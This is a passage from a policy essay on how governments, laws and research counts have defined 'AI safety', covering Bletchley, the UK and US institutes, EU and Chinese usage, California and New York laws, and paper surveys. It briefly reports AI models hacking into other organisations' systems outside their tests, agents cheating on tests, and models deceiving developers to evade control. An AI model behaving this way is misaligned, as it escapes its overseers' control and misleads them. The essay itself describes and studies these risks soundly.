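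State legislators adopted the same vocabulary. In September 2026 California passed a law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly "child safety risk assessments" and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The state's new bills also limit chatbot sessions, Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

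New York followed in October with a law against chatbot behaviour that ABC News calls "unsafe" in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). LaCasse counts 12 categories of forbidden features in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies may not offer users under 18 chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. They will also have to check users' ages and then delete the data they collected to do so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Xinhua reports penalties of up to $25,000.

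The worst of these cases are safety problems in the ordinary sense of the word. If a toy company sold a talking doll that encouraged a child to hurt herself, people would call the doll unsafe, because the child could die and the manufacturer could foresee the danger. Someone who needs "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction may find it inconvenient to share the term, but can't reasonably say that parents are misusing it.

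The milder cases are less clear. A chatbot doesn't injure anyone just by pretending to be human, and a lonely teenager may enjoy its company without coming to harm. Counting every such attachment as a safety failure would be vertical creep. But safety rules often forbid a hazard before it hurts anyone. Regulators ban loose buttons on soft toys even though not every child with such a toy will choke, and New York's ban on building emotional dependency can be defended in the same way if the dependency leads to serious harm often enough.

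Two problems can both be called "AI safety" and still require different experts. Vykhrest wants experts in child development to help design AI for minors, and mental health professionals to join the teams that build AI companions. A child psychologist could probably improve a chatbot's replies to a depressed 15-year-old, but would have no special knowledge of how to stop a model from evading its monitors.

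## What governments have meant by "AI safety"

Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments used the word "safety" in an American executive order, at an international summit and in the names of several new institutes, but they rarely defined it. In most of the official texts, readers have to infer its meaning from which harms the drafters listed under "safety" and which they put under other headings.

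### An executive order and a summit

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its list of definitions has 33 entries, from "agency" to "watermarking", but none for "safety" or "AI safety".

The order has eight guiding principles. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", and there are separate principles for civil rights, privacy, workers and consumers. The order treats discrimination as a serious problem, but places it under civil rights. The principle on consumers also mentions mistakes that could "jeopardize safety or rights", which suggests that the drafters considered safety and rights distinct.

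A single principle covers both safety and security. It calls for tests to help ensure that AI systems work as intended, resist misuse and comply with federal law. The dangers it lists are in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but it also includes a commitment to labels that tell people when AI has generated a picture or text.

The order is most exact about "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. In the order's three examples, a model could help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control by deception.

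Companies had to tell the government about any such model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and report what their red teams had found about biological weapons and self-replication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought a fairly small biology model could be as dangerous as a much larger general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

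Two days after Biden signed it, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government, as host, had planned a narrow agenda focused on two dangers from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. People might misuse these models or lose control of them. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policies, but said it did not mean to play down these issues.

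The text the countries agreed on, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), covers much more but doesn't define safety either. The signatories call human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, among other things, "critically important". They then discuss the "particular safety risks" of frontier models, which they say could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

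The Oxford ethicist John Tasioulas complained that this declaration stretched safety to cover nearly all values. The wording partly supports him. In the first paragraph, the signatories ask for AI to be safe in a way that makes it "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", as if being responsible were part of being safe. Further down, however, "safety" appears in a long list of issues that also includes fairness and privacy. If the drafters had thought safety already included fairness, they would have had no reason to list both. They also use the term "safety risks" only for the frontier risks. Tasioulas's complaint applies better to a different British document from the same month.

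### The British definition

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for a new state body to test advanced models. The document's glossary defines AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental. They can be physical, psychological, social, economic or of some other type, and can affect one person, an organisation or the whole world.

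The British definition is about as broad as a definition can be. Unlike the engineering meaning, it specifies neither a tolerable level of risk nor a particular setting. It includes deliberate harm, which accident research left out, and harm to a single person, which the catastrophic meaning leaves out. It closely resembles the "Safety Conception" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later described. Officials called it a working definition and acknowledged that people disagreed about the term.

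The institute's actual job was narrower. It would concentrate on the most advanced systems and look at narrow AI only where the potential for harm was high. Officials expected its early tests to cover four areas:

- abilities that criminals or terrorists could use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and discrimination
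- how well a system's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or make copies of itself

The institute would not declare any system "safe". In safety engineering, the ISO/IEC guide discourages the adjective for a similar reason.

Alondra Nelson dates the narrowing of "AI safety" to the founding of this institute. On paper, though, the founding document broadened the term by putting bias and discrimination under "safety" more plainly than Biden's order had, even though his administration had published Nelson's Blueprint. Her account better fits the summit's agenda and what later happened to the institute.

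The Ada Lovelace Institute got most of the broad official definition it argued for in 2023. It had pointed out that "AI safety" had no settled meaning, and it wanted the government to use the term for keeping people and society safe from the whole range of harms. It sorted these harms into four kinds. Accidents include both a self-driving car crash and a recruitment program that discriminates. Misuse includes deliberate disinformation. Supply-chain harms come from the way companies make AI, for example through poor working conditions or environmental damage. Structural harms are changes to whole societies, such as a few companies gaining too much power.

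The case for a broad definition is stronger in government than in a research paper, because a government's choice of words can decide which problems get staff and money, while researchers who dislike a paper's definition can publish their own. But the British example also shows that a definition can achieve little without a budget behind it. "Harms from AI" would easily cover badly paid data workers, but none of the institute's four areas of testing covered them, so the list of areas mattered more than the glossary.

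### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

In May 2024 the new American AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its strategic vision. The vision rests on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. Neither principle specifies which harms count, and almost anyone in the field could accept both. The institute described its remit as a spectrum of risks, including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Including individual rights left room for harms from the use of AI in bank lending.

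The same week, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The signatories at Bletchley had looked forward to more "AI Safety Summits", but this summit's name did not include "safety". Safety was now one of three related goals, along with innovation and inclusivity, and the declaration does not define any of them.

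The next day, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement with a section for each goal. In the safety section, they promise to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", and they list transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight among the principles of safety and security. They describe only two dangers in any detail, both severe. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

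Energy use is covered under innovation rather than safety, and fair access, vulnerable groups and linguistic diversity are mostly covered under inclusivity. This arrangement may have relieved some of the pressure to broaden "safety", because ministers who cared about linguistic diversity could get a paragraph on it without calling it a safety issue.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, but they left that work for later. The plan is closer to engineering than anything in the Bletchley text, since it treats safety as a matter of how much risk is too much.

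### The International AI Safety Reports

The countries at Bletchley had also agreed to commission a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, published in January 2025, was called the *International AI Safety Report*. The new title dropped "Advanced", much as "AGI safety" had become "AI safety".

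The 2025 report covers only general-purpose AI, but it considers a wide range of risks. Its glossary describes a safe system, roughly, as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. The body of the report divides risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fake images, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks include unemployment, dependence on a few companies, and problems with privacy, copyright and the environment.

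Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities and dropped the previous year's sections on bias, copyright and the environment. The edition still covers more than catastrophes. One section, on human autonomy, discusses people's growing reliance on AI, including emotional attachment to AI companions.

### The six cases in the official texts

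In the table, "No" means that a text does not treat the harm as a safety issue, though it may address the harm under another name.

| Text | Car | Loans | Teenager | Pictures | Pathogen | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK institute's founding paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
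| US institute's vision, 2024 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul texts, 2024 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The executive order's three doubtful cells all come from its definition of red-teaming. The order classes discrimination as a civil rights issue, but it also makes red-teaming one of the main tools for safety and defines it as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "undesirable system behaviors". A tester following that definition could report the unfair loans, the chatbot's replies to the teenager and Gemini's images of the founding fathers during a safety test.

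It is unclear whether the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration would count a crash involving an AI-driven car as an AI safety problem. They mention transport only as one of the areas of daily life in which AI poses risks. But they also write of "particular" safety risks at the frontier, which implies that other AI poses ordinary safety risks, and a car crash would be the obvious example.

The embarrassing pictures are the only uncertain case under the British paper's definition, which includes economic harm to organisations. If Google lost customers because of the pictures, it was a victim, and preventing its embarrassment was AI safety. The wording allows this reading, though probably nobody in the government intended it.

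Whether the American institute would count the loan case as AI safety depends on how seriously it took "individual rights". The teenager's case depends on whether one person's depression is a matter of public safety. In the Seoul texts, "the full spectrum" would cover any harm, but the examples and the separate section on inclusivity suggest a narrower meaning.

The 2025 report counts bias as a malfunction, so the loan case qualifies if the bank uses a general-purpose model. Gemini's pictures are harder to classify because they resulted from an attempt to correct a bias. It is unclear whether the teenager's case qualifies, because the report covers bad advice from chatbots, but the harm here comes less from any one piece of advice than from months of conversation.

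The pathogen and the escape are the only cases with a "Yes" in every row. Governments disagreed with each other about every other case, and sometimes contradicted themselves. More surprisingly, both editions of a report with "AI Safety" in its title leave out the car crash, which safety engineers would put first. The reports cover general-purpose models, and driving software does only one kind of task.

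### "Safety component" and *anquan*

The sense of "safety" that applies to cars is well established in European law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The Act also defines risk the way engineers do, since it builds on decades of EU law about the safety of lifts, toys and medical devices.

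Software that spots pedestrians is a safety component in this sense, although separate vehicle laws set most of the detailed requirements. The bank's model is not a safety component, but the Act still treats AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk because it appears on a separate list of sensitive uses. Such systems are subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. European legislators could therefore regulate unfair lending strictly without treating it as a safety problem.

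The EU also uses "safety" in another sense. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models has a "Safety and Security" chapter for the most powerful ones. Under it, companies must always consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. "Safety" in EU documents can therefore mean that a lift's brakes work or that a model won't help start an epidemic.

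The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it appears in the terms for "seat belt" and "national security". A Chinese official who signs a text on "AI *anquan*" may be thinking of crashes, hackers, threats to the state or all of them, and readers can tell which only from the context.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee used the word in this wide way in 2024, in a document officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. The risks it lists include stolen data, poisoned training material, discrimination, disinformation and the possibility that AI will one day become uncontrollable. An English reader would probably call the stolen data a security problem, the discrimination an ethical one and the loss of control a safety one, but the Chinese word covers all three.

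Chinese officials used a broad term and still included loss of control in the framework's list, which suggests that a broad term doesn't make it impossible to think about extinction. The framework doesn't show how much attention they gave that item compared with the others.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The two names could be translated identically into Chinese, which can use the same word for "safety" and "security".

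The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things the institute planned to test. They are easier to reconcile with each other if the institute had never done much work on bias, in which case the government dropped a promise more than existing work. The institute kept its research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. It also kept some of its work on society, including large experiments on how well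 chatbots change people's political opinions.

The new name doesn't fit the government's glossary. In 2023 officials had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them, steal them or leak information about them. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen protects people from the system, so it would count as safety under the glossary. "Security" in the new name means national security and protection from crime. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission without using either word, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

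The American institute lost the word "safety" from its name four months later. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at President Trump's direction. Lutnick complained at the time that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new name also avoided a word that many conservatives had come to associate with "woke AI".

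Supporters of the institute were relieved that it still existed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". There is some evidence for this, since the centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI developers, and NIST's news pages list joint work with the British institute both before and after the two bodies changed their names.

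The mandate did change, however. The centre now has a third name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks. The first of these nearly match those that SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reprinted from the 2025 announcement, except that "AI" has become "SI". The centre is to test commercial systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and its mandate no longer includes individual rights.

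CAISI has also gained tasks that have little to do with safety in any of the senses discussed so far. It compares American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries, and looks for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in the foreign ones. It is supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and ensure US dominance of international standards. Testing an industry's products can conflict with promoting the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission once did both, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason, though CAISI, unlike the commission, has no power to license anything.

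The mandate is least clear about loss of control. It does not name this risk, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude it, since nobody can demonstrate an irreversible escape in advance. But the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in tests, and in 2026 it issued advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. Its staff therefore seem to be studying some of the behaviour that might precede a loss of control.

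The international network linking these bodies also changed its name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The word "measurement" describes the members' work without implying a view about which harms matter.

When both countries renamed their institutes, they also narrowed the official meaning of "AI safety". They dropped fairness and kept weapons and cyberattacks, which is roughly what people who wanted to reserve the term for catastrophes had asked for. However, the institutes no longer have "safety" in their names.

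### The White House accord and the laws on catastrophe

The centre's third name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains that "super intelligence" here means AI.

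Yampolskiy and Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far cleverer than any human. A federal agency that follows the order may now have to use the word for the program that sorts its mail. The order diluted, in the strict sense, a term that people worried about extinction had chosen because it was specific.

The accord's contents are much narrower than its name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

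1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and afterwards. This includes risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
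4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The list of risks clearly covers the pathogen and mostly covers the escape, but it does not include the car, the bank, the teenager or the pictures. The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had got into other organisations' systems or otherwise gone outside the tests they were supposed to be taking. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for "AI safety", so the term here means something close to its catastrophic sense, with hacking added.

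The layers would look familiar to a safety engineer, who is used to independent inspection, but the accord doesn't set a tolerable level of risk for the auditor to check against. It also isn't law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

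State legislators have been more exact, because courts have to decide whether a law applies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

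Suppose a novice uses a frontier model's expert help to make a pathogen. Under the law, the incident is a catastrophe if it seriously injures 60 people, but not if it injures 40 and does little property damage. Even an epidemic 1,000 times as bad as the 60-injury case would not be an existential risk. Legislators needed a threshold that a company could plan for and a prosecutor could prove had been crossed, and "drastic loss of humanity's future" would not have given them one.

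The law also uses the word "safety" in "critical safety incidents", which companies must report to the state. These include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

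New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a similar structure. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's law on catastrophic risk covers a car that hits one pedestrian, an unfair loan, an offensive picture or a teenager's depression.

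California's chatbot law of 2026 requires "child safety risk assessments". A company with a large model and teenage customers in California now has to publish one safety document about disasters with more than 50 victims and another about how its chatbot might harm a child. Both laws use the word "safety", but there is little risk of confusion because each defines the harm it covers.

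## What counts of the research literature show

Most studies of the AI safety literature count papers that fit a definition chosen by the researchers. Very few track use of the phrase "AI safety", and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose one paper describes a face recogniser that works in bad light and never mentions safety, while another uses the phrase "AI safety" to describe work on making chatbots more polite. A researcher who defines safety as reliability would count the face recogniser paper. One who defines it as preventing catastrophes would count neither. Anyone tracking the phrase would count only the chatbot paper.

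A count of papers that applies the same definition to every year can show whether a subject has grown, but not whether the meaning of "AI safety" has changed. Such counts also show what research the term might cover and how much the size of the field depends on where someone draws its boundaries. Measuring dilution directly would require a study of how people use the phrase.

### What the search terms bring in

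In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases of academic work for papers from 1985 to 2019. They counted AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, alongside technical work and AI policy. For each topic, they adjusted the search until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that research had increased sharply since 2015 and that most of the growth came from interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, while reward hacking received little attention.

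Their search terms for AI ethics included "machine ethics", "friendly AI", and "existential risk" combined with "AI". A paper on human extinction would therefore have counted as ethics, whereas later studies put such papers under safety. The technical searches returned many papers on fairly ordinary machine learning. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords.

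Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read the papers themselves. They searched two databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly explain why safe AI was needed, or applied only to one narrow use.

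The review sorted its papers into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers errors and oddities in data that cause a model to make mistakes, such as mislabelled photographs. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk.

The search terms probably explain part of this result. "Robust" is the standard statistical word for a method that still works when a few data points are bad, so a search for it was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers. The rule against narrow applications may also have excluded work that a safety engineer would consider central, such as a paper on braking in self-driving taxis.

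Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so their review misses most of the field's recent growth. They also left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted before peer review), where people worried about extinction often publish. The review is good evidence that much peer-reviewed safety research was about problems other than extinction, which is why Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a more inclusive idea of the field. It is weaker evidence of how large each part of the field was.

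*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses an even wider search. It counts a paper at a leading AI or language-processing conference as safety research if its title or abstract contains terms related to safety, harm, threats or risk, or to narrower topics such as toxicity and false information. By this test, safety research rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. There were too many papers to check by hand, and some matches may be accidental. "Risk", for example, is also a technical term for a model's expected error.

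Despite this broad search, Chalkidis and Søgaard found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' minds, such as addiction to chatbots. Companies and legislators now treat cases like the depressed teenager's as a major safety issue, but researchers at these conferences had hardly begun to study them.

### Safety and ethics at the big conferences

The largest recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), uses a much narrower definition of safety. It covers 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable" systems against dangers such as misuse,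 loss of control or catastrophe. A second pass removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Under Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad test, the share grew by only about a third between 2022 and 2025, so both the field's size and its growth rate depend on the definition.

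Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025 by 1,282 papers to 1,213. The lead of 69 papers is small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. When Silva and Oduro repeated the work with a different language model, about 15% of the second-pass decisions differed. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of these differences and agreed with the original model's decision in 29. The lead is more convincing at the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Over the whole six years, ethics still had almost twice as many papers as safety.

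Safety and ethics papers also tend to come from different people. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classed the 2,874 that matched only safety keywords as purely safety and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics. The other 609 matched both.

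The researchers then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Shuffling the labels at random did not produce such a strong separation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 51% of these people had matched keywords from both lists, which suggests that the camps are less isolated than the 83.1% figure implies.

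Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so it mostly reflects that a few researchers in any field have very many co-authors.

The separation fits Dean and colleagues' view that AI safety and fair machine learning had no common origin. If "AI safety" covers both fields, it covers two groups that seldom work together. Still, co-authorship records don't show what either group calls its work.

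### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's by matching titles, which gave 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of these as safety, and the table shows how Silva and Oduro classified those 1,882.

| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 | Papers (approximate) | What the class covers |
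|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3% | 514 | Highly capable systems and severe risks |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 | Robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 | Papers with no safety, ethics or reliability focus |
| AI ethics | 9.6% | 181 | Harms such as bias and loss of privacy |

Only about a quarter of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety met Silva and Oduro's definition. Roytburg and Miller had asked their language model for research on making advanced AI "robust, reliable" and making it "behave as intended". Their keywords included "testing" and "validation" as well as "shutdown problem" and "AI arms race". Silva and Oduro put reliability in a separate class so that ordinary improvements in it would not count as safety.

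The papers that ended up in general machine learning often used safety terms in another sense. Silva and Oduro give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to be cautious about actions it has little data on.

Much of what the narrow definition excludes was part of AI safety in 2016. Amodei and colleagues' five problems included coping with unfamiliar conditions and exploring safely. A paper that tackled either problem in a narrow system could now count as reliability or general machine learning. The definition also classifies similar attacks in a way a safety engineer would find backwards. Research on stickers that make a car's vision software misread a stop sign counts as reliability, although such an attack could kill someone. Research on tricking a chatbot into writing a racist joke, which wouldn't kill anyone, probably counts as safety because Silva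 and Oduro include attacks on language models.

The two studies agreed much more about ethics. Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, and moved only 4.7% of them to safety. In this comparison, the classifiers seldom disagreed about whether a paper was safety or ethics, although public arguments about "AI safety" are often about whether it includes fairness. The classifiers disagreed far more about the boundary between safety and general work on making machine learning function properly.

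The count of 514 papers is based on Silva and Oduro's first screening. Their second screening removed 31% of all the papers they had first classified as safety. If it removed the same share of the 514, about 350 would remain. The number may be higher, because papers that two studies agree on are probably clearer cases than most.

A broader definition doesn't guarantee a larger count. Silva and Oduro's first screening found 3,172 safety papers, but only about 680 of them were among the matched papers. Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, and their keyword filter may have missed papers that used newer terms.

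### Twenty-eight papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk

Silva and Oduro also gave each of their 2,182 safety papers one main topic. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72%. Four topics closely tied to fears of catastrophe account for just 28 papers, or 1.3%:

- scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims: 14
- tests for dangerous capabilities: 11
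- control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators: 2
- biorisk: 1

Silva and Oduro treat these 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, and find the number surprisingly low for a field that talks so much about catastrophe in public. But the count excludes related work on scalable oversight, monitoring, the theory of agents, and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them). Including these topics brings the total to 199 papers, or 9%. Some of the interpretability papers may have the same purpose, since a researcher might examine a model's internal workings to detect when it is lying, but each paper is counted only under its main topic.

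The classifier also used only titles and abstracts. A researcher who studies deception because it could lead to disaster may not say so in a 200-word abstract written for other specialists.

The choice of publications probably matters more. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports. They also left out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities could well appear. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their tests of whether a model can help with weapons or evade control in system cards, which are not conference papers. So the figure of 28 doesn't measure how much work on these dangers exists.

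A similar count gives a somewhat higher figure. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 55,794 papers accepted by the three largest machine learning conferences since 2019. It finds 2,328 safety papers, of which 101, or 4.3%, are about scheming (34), dangerous capabilities (55), control (9) or biorisk (3). The post includes papers from 2026, when these topics were more established. It uses similar classes and a language model from the same developer, DeepSeek, so it isn't a fully independent check.

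Both counts suggest that these topics are rare at major conferences, even under definitions written with catastrophe in mind. The 6.4% figure for papers about AI safety is far too high as an estimate of the share about preventing extinction.

By the post's count, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in AI safety. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, which is a minimum because the search could have missed some links. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from outside the organisations that had specialised in the subject, although the post doesn't show how many of the newcomers call their work "AI safety".

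### Evidence about the words

Silva and Oduro have some evidence about vocabulary that doesn't depend on their four classes. They argue that the narrow definition of safety ignores harm to Black people, so they looked at how abstracts described racial harm. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety, alone or together with the language of ethics. If academics had come to use "safety" to cover bias, the number should have been much higher. The result covers only race and only conference papers up to 2025, and journalists and companies may well use the word differently.

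The best evidence about a company comes from *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 13 times in 2016, 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so some of the increase could come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles.

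The phrases around the word "safety" changed too. Wilfley and colleagues found "concrete safety problem" in the early years and "safety gym environment" (a set of training exercises for software agents) in 2019. "Safety bounty" and "safety incident" came next, followed in 2023 and 2024 by "safety risk" and the name of the company's safety and security committee. By 2025, typical phrases included "safety check" and "safety testing". The word seems to have spread from research problems to the routine procedures of a company with products to sell. But a "safety check" could be a check for erotica or for instructions on making a pathogen, so these phrases don't show whether the word came to cover more kinds of harm.

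A word's meaning can shift even when its frequency changes little. In the same study, "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 it mostly meant the rule by which a program chooses its next action, as in "policy gradient". By 2024 it often meant rules for people and companies, as in "usage policy".

Newspapers wrote about AI's dangers more often after ChatGPT's release, though this doesn't show that they used the phrase "AI safety" more often. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after the release, using software that recognises the kind of situation a sentence describes. The share of warnings roughly tripled, and descriptions of risky situations nearly doubled. References to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain the danger also became more common. If journalists use "AI safety" in the same way, many readers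 will have to guess which harm they mean.

One way linguists track changes of meaning is to represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They do this separately for each period and see which words are closest to the one they are studying. With this method, *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) found that "collaboration" was close to "infrastructure" and "deployment" in 2008, but close to "social" and "facebook" by 2011. *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of dated texts in many languages, includes a test on the word "AI". In the 2010s the closest words often came from video games, where "AI" usually means the computer-controlled opponents. By 2020 and 2021 they included words for algorithms and technology.

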